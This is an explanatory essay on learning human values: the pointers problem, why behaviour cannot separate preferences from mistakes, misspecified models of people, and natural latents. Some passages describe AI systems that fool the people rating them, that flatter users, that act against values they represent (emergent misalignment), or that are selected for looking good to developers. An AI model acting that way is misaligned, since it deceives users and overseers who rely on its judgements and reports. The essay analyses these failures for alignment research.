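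If some pictures show mass graves, they will probably be news photographs, and the person will rate those worlds low. The AI may then learn only that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Suppose the person values a world without genocide at 100 and a world with one at 0, and ordinary pictures leave them thinking that a genocide is 2% likely. They rate every world with ordinary pictures at 98, including one where a genocide is hidden. If a misleading photograph of a peaceful world makes them think a genocide is 60% likely, they rate that world at only 40. An AI that chose between these two worlds by their ratings would choose the one with the genocide.

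The ratings are the person's estimates, E[U(Z) | pictures], where Z is the state of the things they care about and U(Z) is how much they value that state. The person wants U(Z) itself to be high, whatever the pictures show.

### The pointers problem

An AI can't simply aim for a high U(Z), because Z consists of latent variables in the person's own model of the world. People value other people, trees and friendships, which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in the AI's model of it, correspond to those latent variables, and what it means for them to correspond.

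Wentworth poses the problem for an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Even this reasoner may never learn the value of Z. They may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out. They also don't need to think about most of what they value. Someone choosing a birthday present only has to compare how happy each present would make the recipient. They can ignore the happiness of a stranger in Peru, though they value that too, because the present won't affect it.

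People can value things that don't exist. Wentworth, who took the problem's name from Abram Demski's earlier posts, uses the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Merely believing that they are happy would not satisfy this person. An AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable for the happiness of ghosts, so it has nothing to increase.

Suppose someone tells the truth and looks after their relatives mainly because they believe this keeps their ancestors' ghosts at peace. The AI can't ignore the ghosts, as it could if they mattered only to one small wish among many. On learning that there are no ghosts, the person might find other reasons for the same conduct or abandon it. They might also distrust their first reaction and want time to think. Even an AI that could predict the reaction perfectly wouldn't know whether to treat it as what the person values.

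Less exotic concepts raise the same difficulty. Some psychologists regard depression as a set of symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, that reinforce one another without a single hidden cause. An AI might model each symptom accurately and have no variable for depression, yet a person who asks for its help wants to be less depressed. The AI will predict the symptoms less well if it adopts the person's model, but the person's request may be undefined in the AI's own model.

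People handle a milder version of this when they consult specialists. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression more accurately than they can, even if the psychiatrist thinks about it in different terms. An AI could also aim to produce estimates that the patient would trust more than their own if they knew how the AI worked. If it instead aimed to match the patient's estimates, it could succeed by fooling the patient. This approach works for depression but not for ghosts, because the most trustworthy estimate is that ghosts don't exist.

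### Why behaviour does not fix values

Researchers could watch what people do to try to avoid questions about what their concepts refer to. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, from someone's behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the actions with the highest reward, apart from some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make.

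Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which turns any reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π. The argument starts from two premises:

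- The observer already knows π and how the environment works, so further observation can't help.
- The observer assumes nothing about the planner.

Every reward function fits a person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. Suppose a commuter in Leeds carries an umbrella on rainy days, except on Mondays. At least four accounts predict exactly this behaviour.

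| Planner | Reward | Why the commuter gets wet on Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but forgetful on Mondays | R, for staying dry | They forget the umbrella |
| The reverse of that planner | −R, for getting wet | They get what they want by accident |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the commuter actually does, 0 for anything else | They want to leave the umbrella at home |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 for everything | They are following a fixed routine |

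The second account works because the reverse planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so the two changes of sign cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Reversing the fully rational account in the same way gives a fully anti-rational planner, which always chooses the worst action under a reward function that penalises everything the commuter does.

The choice of account can matter a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, under some reward function the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

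### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into π by a short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
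2. A few lines added to a program for π produce the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts, so these are all close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward takes only a few more lines, so a sensible account and its opposite are about equally long.
4. A sensible account is probably longer than the shortest ones, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad each one was.

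Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the commuter does is 1,000,000 bits long. The indifferent account, on which the commuter wants nothing, might take 1,000,100 bits. The sensible account might take 1,050,000, and its opposite might differ from it by only a few dozen bits. If we preferred shorter programs, we would choose the indifferent account.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is qualitative. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include this. People also disagree on what counts as a mistake, and the same person's answer can change with how the question is worded. But even if the fourth step is wrong, the third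 leaves a choice between what people want and its exact opposite, and nothing guarantees that the right one is slightly shorter.

### Adding assumptions about people

In practice, people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One example would be that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. This rules out the reversed account of the commuter, just as assuming that reporters are usually right rules out the account of the Leeds weather in which wet and dry days are swapped.

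That assumption doesn't rule out the fully rational account, in which the commuter wanted to get wet on Mondays. If asked, the commuter might well complain about forgetting the umbrella. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner whose output doesn't depend on reward can produce complaints as easily as any other behaviour. The complaint is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people usually report their regrets honestly. This is a reasonable assumption, but developers who make it go beyond what the behaviour alone shows.

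Another possible way to learn what a person values is to examine how they make decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and stays in even though the opponent is betting with great confidence. The player may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or may want to flatter the opponent by losing and have concluded from the opponent's confidence that they will lose. These two explanations give the player exactly opposite reward functions. If we could read the player's decision procedure, we could see whether the player estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether they stay in when that chance is high or when it is low.

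This works only if we know which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. Researchers have the same difficulty when they interpret a network's activations, and it would arise with a brain too, because neither has labelled variables.

### When the model of human error is wrong

Developers could take their assumptions from psychology. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), some researchers have built methods that allow for people's impatience and attitudes to risk, and others have tried to learn people's biases from data. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. But Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right.

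A model is misspecified if none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that more data can't correct this. Suppose y = x², but a researcher fits a straight line. If x ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the best line has a slope of 1, and if x ranges from 2 to 3, it has a slope of 5. A million more points from the first range would only make the researcher more certain that the slope is 1. Similarly, a model of people's drink purchases may fit its data well and still misjudge their tastes if it leaves out the weather, because people prefer cold drinks on warm days.

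Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what two models would infer about a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting brings nothing but a small penalty. After six days, a model that assumed rationality with random errors therefore assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. A second model, which allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

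The observer can also be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

Choosing models by how well they predict behaviour can favour a model that is wrong about what a person values. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors about how the person plans may bring its accuracy below 99%. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

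Steinhardt suggests judging models by their predictions in many situations, including ones that never happened. This would expose the error about the boring task, but it would not help with a long-term smoker who would keep smoking in almost any situation, even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that this person values smoking predicts their behaviour very well, yet they may be addicted and wish they could stop. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find people's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. They mention relying on what people choose after long reflection, which is also a normative assumption.

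Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mildly misspecified model of a person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful because they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. The two results are compatible, but developers could rely on the second only if they had evidence that real people meet its conditions.

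### The natural abstraction hypothesis

All these difficulties would shrink if an AI already had the concepts people use to think about their values. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same world will come to use the same high-level variables. Developers would then need only enough labels to indicate which of these variables they mean.

Wentworth explains the idea with trees in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The exact position of each molecule in a tree has almost no predictable effect on anything far away, but an observer can learn something about other trees from the tree's species and size. A system with limited capacity therefore benefits from keeping only a summary. Networks trained only to predict often represent trees with a single neuron or direction. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict just as well without any variable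 for trees, so accurate prediction alone doesn't produce the concept.

Wentworth argues that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values in some simple form. If they do, later training on people's judgements could make a system act on this representation, because that would be an easy way to do well in training. He put the chance of this second step at 10% to 20%, and the chance of both steps happening at about 10%.

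The second step depends on the labels being neither too bad nor too good. Suppose the system's concept of human values matches 90% of the annotators' labels, and a detailed model of the annotators, including their mistakes, would match 95%. On 20 labels, the detailed model fits one more on average, which may not be enough to replace a concept the system already has. On 10,000 labels it fits 500 more, and training will favour it. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when large student models first outperformed their weak teachers and then began to copy the teachers' mistakes. Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no amount and quality of data that works.

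The experiments on language models suggest a further difficulty, because base models already represent the opinions of many kinds of speaker, which helps them predict text. A model may therefore be able to use the concept "what an annotator would approve of" as easily as "what is good for people". If so, a few labels would not reliably train it to use the second.

### Conditions for a natural latent

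Whether two agents must share a concept is partly a mathematical question. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. They assume that each agent's latent variables fully account for the connection between X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

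- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to work out Λ, so the remaining uncertainties H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or very small.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) illustrates natural latents with two pictures. One person draws random green and purple lines, then sends a friend a copy with only the green ones. The friend adds new purple lines at random. Anyone can read the green lines from either picture, and someone who knows them learns nothing about one picture's purple lines from the other's. The green lines are therefore a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is also approximately a natural latent, and one can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas.

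Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent can always compute its latent variable from the second agent's, whichever latent variable the second agent uses, exactly when the first agent's variable is natural. Suppose the first agent's variable, Λ, is natural. Then X₁ and X₂ each contain the information in Λ. The second agent's latent variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must contain that information too. Conversely, the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, or X₂. If the first agent can always compute Λ from the second agent's variable, it must therefore be able to compute Λ from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

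The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

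Rain in Leeds is not a natural latent between the posts of two careless reporters. In the account where it rains on 30% of days, the uncertainty about rain is 0.88 bits before any post, and one reporter's post lowers it only to about 0.55. But if 40 such reporters err independently and we split them into two groups of 20, we can identify wet days almost without error from either group's posts, so rain is very nearly a natural latent. Whether a variable qualifies depends on which two observables we choose.

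### Could human values qualify?

Many of the things people value could meet the conditions. A genocide leaves survivors' accounts, graves and changes in satellite images, and an investigator could often establish that it happened from any one of these. The pictures in Wentworth's example happened to show none of this evidence, but an AI with other evidence could still have the concept. Ghosts do not meet the conditions, because the theorem applies only where both agents make the same predictions, and believers expect to see and hear things that an accurate model does not predict. A private feeling that never affects what someone says or does fails the redundancy condition.

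Values themselves are a harder case. If we randomly divided everything people have written and done into two halves, we could learn from either half that people dislike pain and love their children. Widely shared values like these are therefore close to redundant, but values that differ from person to person, or that concern situations nobody has yet considered, are not.

Mediation is a bigger obstacle. Even if we knew people's values, we could still predict much of one half of the record from the other, because both halves also reflect the same languages, beliefs and mistakes. A natural latent between the halves would have to include all of these. Common misconceptions are as easy to recover from either half as common values are, so the conditions can't separate misconceptions from values.

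The theorem also doesn't rule out the sign reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It says that two natural latents over the same observables can each be computed from the other, which is also true of a reward function and its negative. A few reliable labels would help here, because they could show which sign people intend.

The evidence that learners converge is encouraging but limited. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn new words from a few examples and that separately trained networks develop similar representations. But most of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so they may share human concepts because of the data rather than because any learner would find them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the literature on natural latents for having too few worked examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. *Natural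 abstractions*, an online review, estimates that the field has only one to ten full-time researchers.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An AI can have an accurate concept of human values without aiming to satisfy them. A con artist needs to know what the victim cares about, and a model that flatters users can use what it knows about their values to predict what they will enjoy hearing. If editing a model's representation of human values changed its output, that would show that the model uses the representation, but not that it aims to satisfy those values.

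Models that showed emergent misalignment gave harmful answers on many subjects. To choose such answers so widely, a model needs some representation of what people regard as harmful. These models therefore appear to have kept that representation while acting against it.

In 2020, before today's assistants, Wentworth estimated that a simple representation of human values was much more likely than the further step of acting on it. Assistants can now explain in detail what most people would object to, which supports his estimate for the representation but provides little evidence about his estimate for acting on it.

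Wentworth most expects failure to come from how developers select systems. They try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, which favours systems that look good to the developers, whether or not they are good. If a system acted on a basically correct model of human values, it could help design its successors without passing on the errors of a rough approximation. But he says the developers would have no sure way to tell that this had happened.
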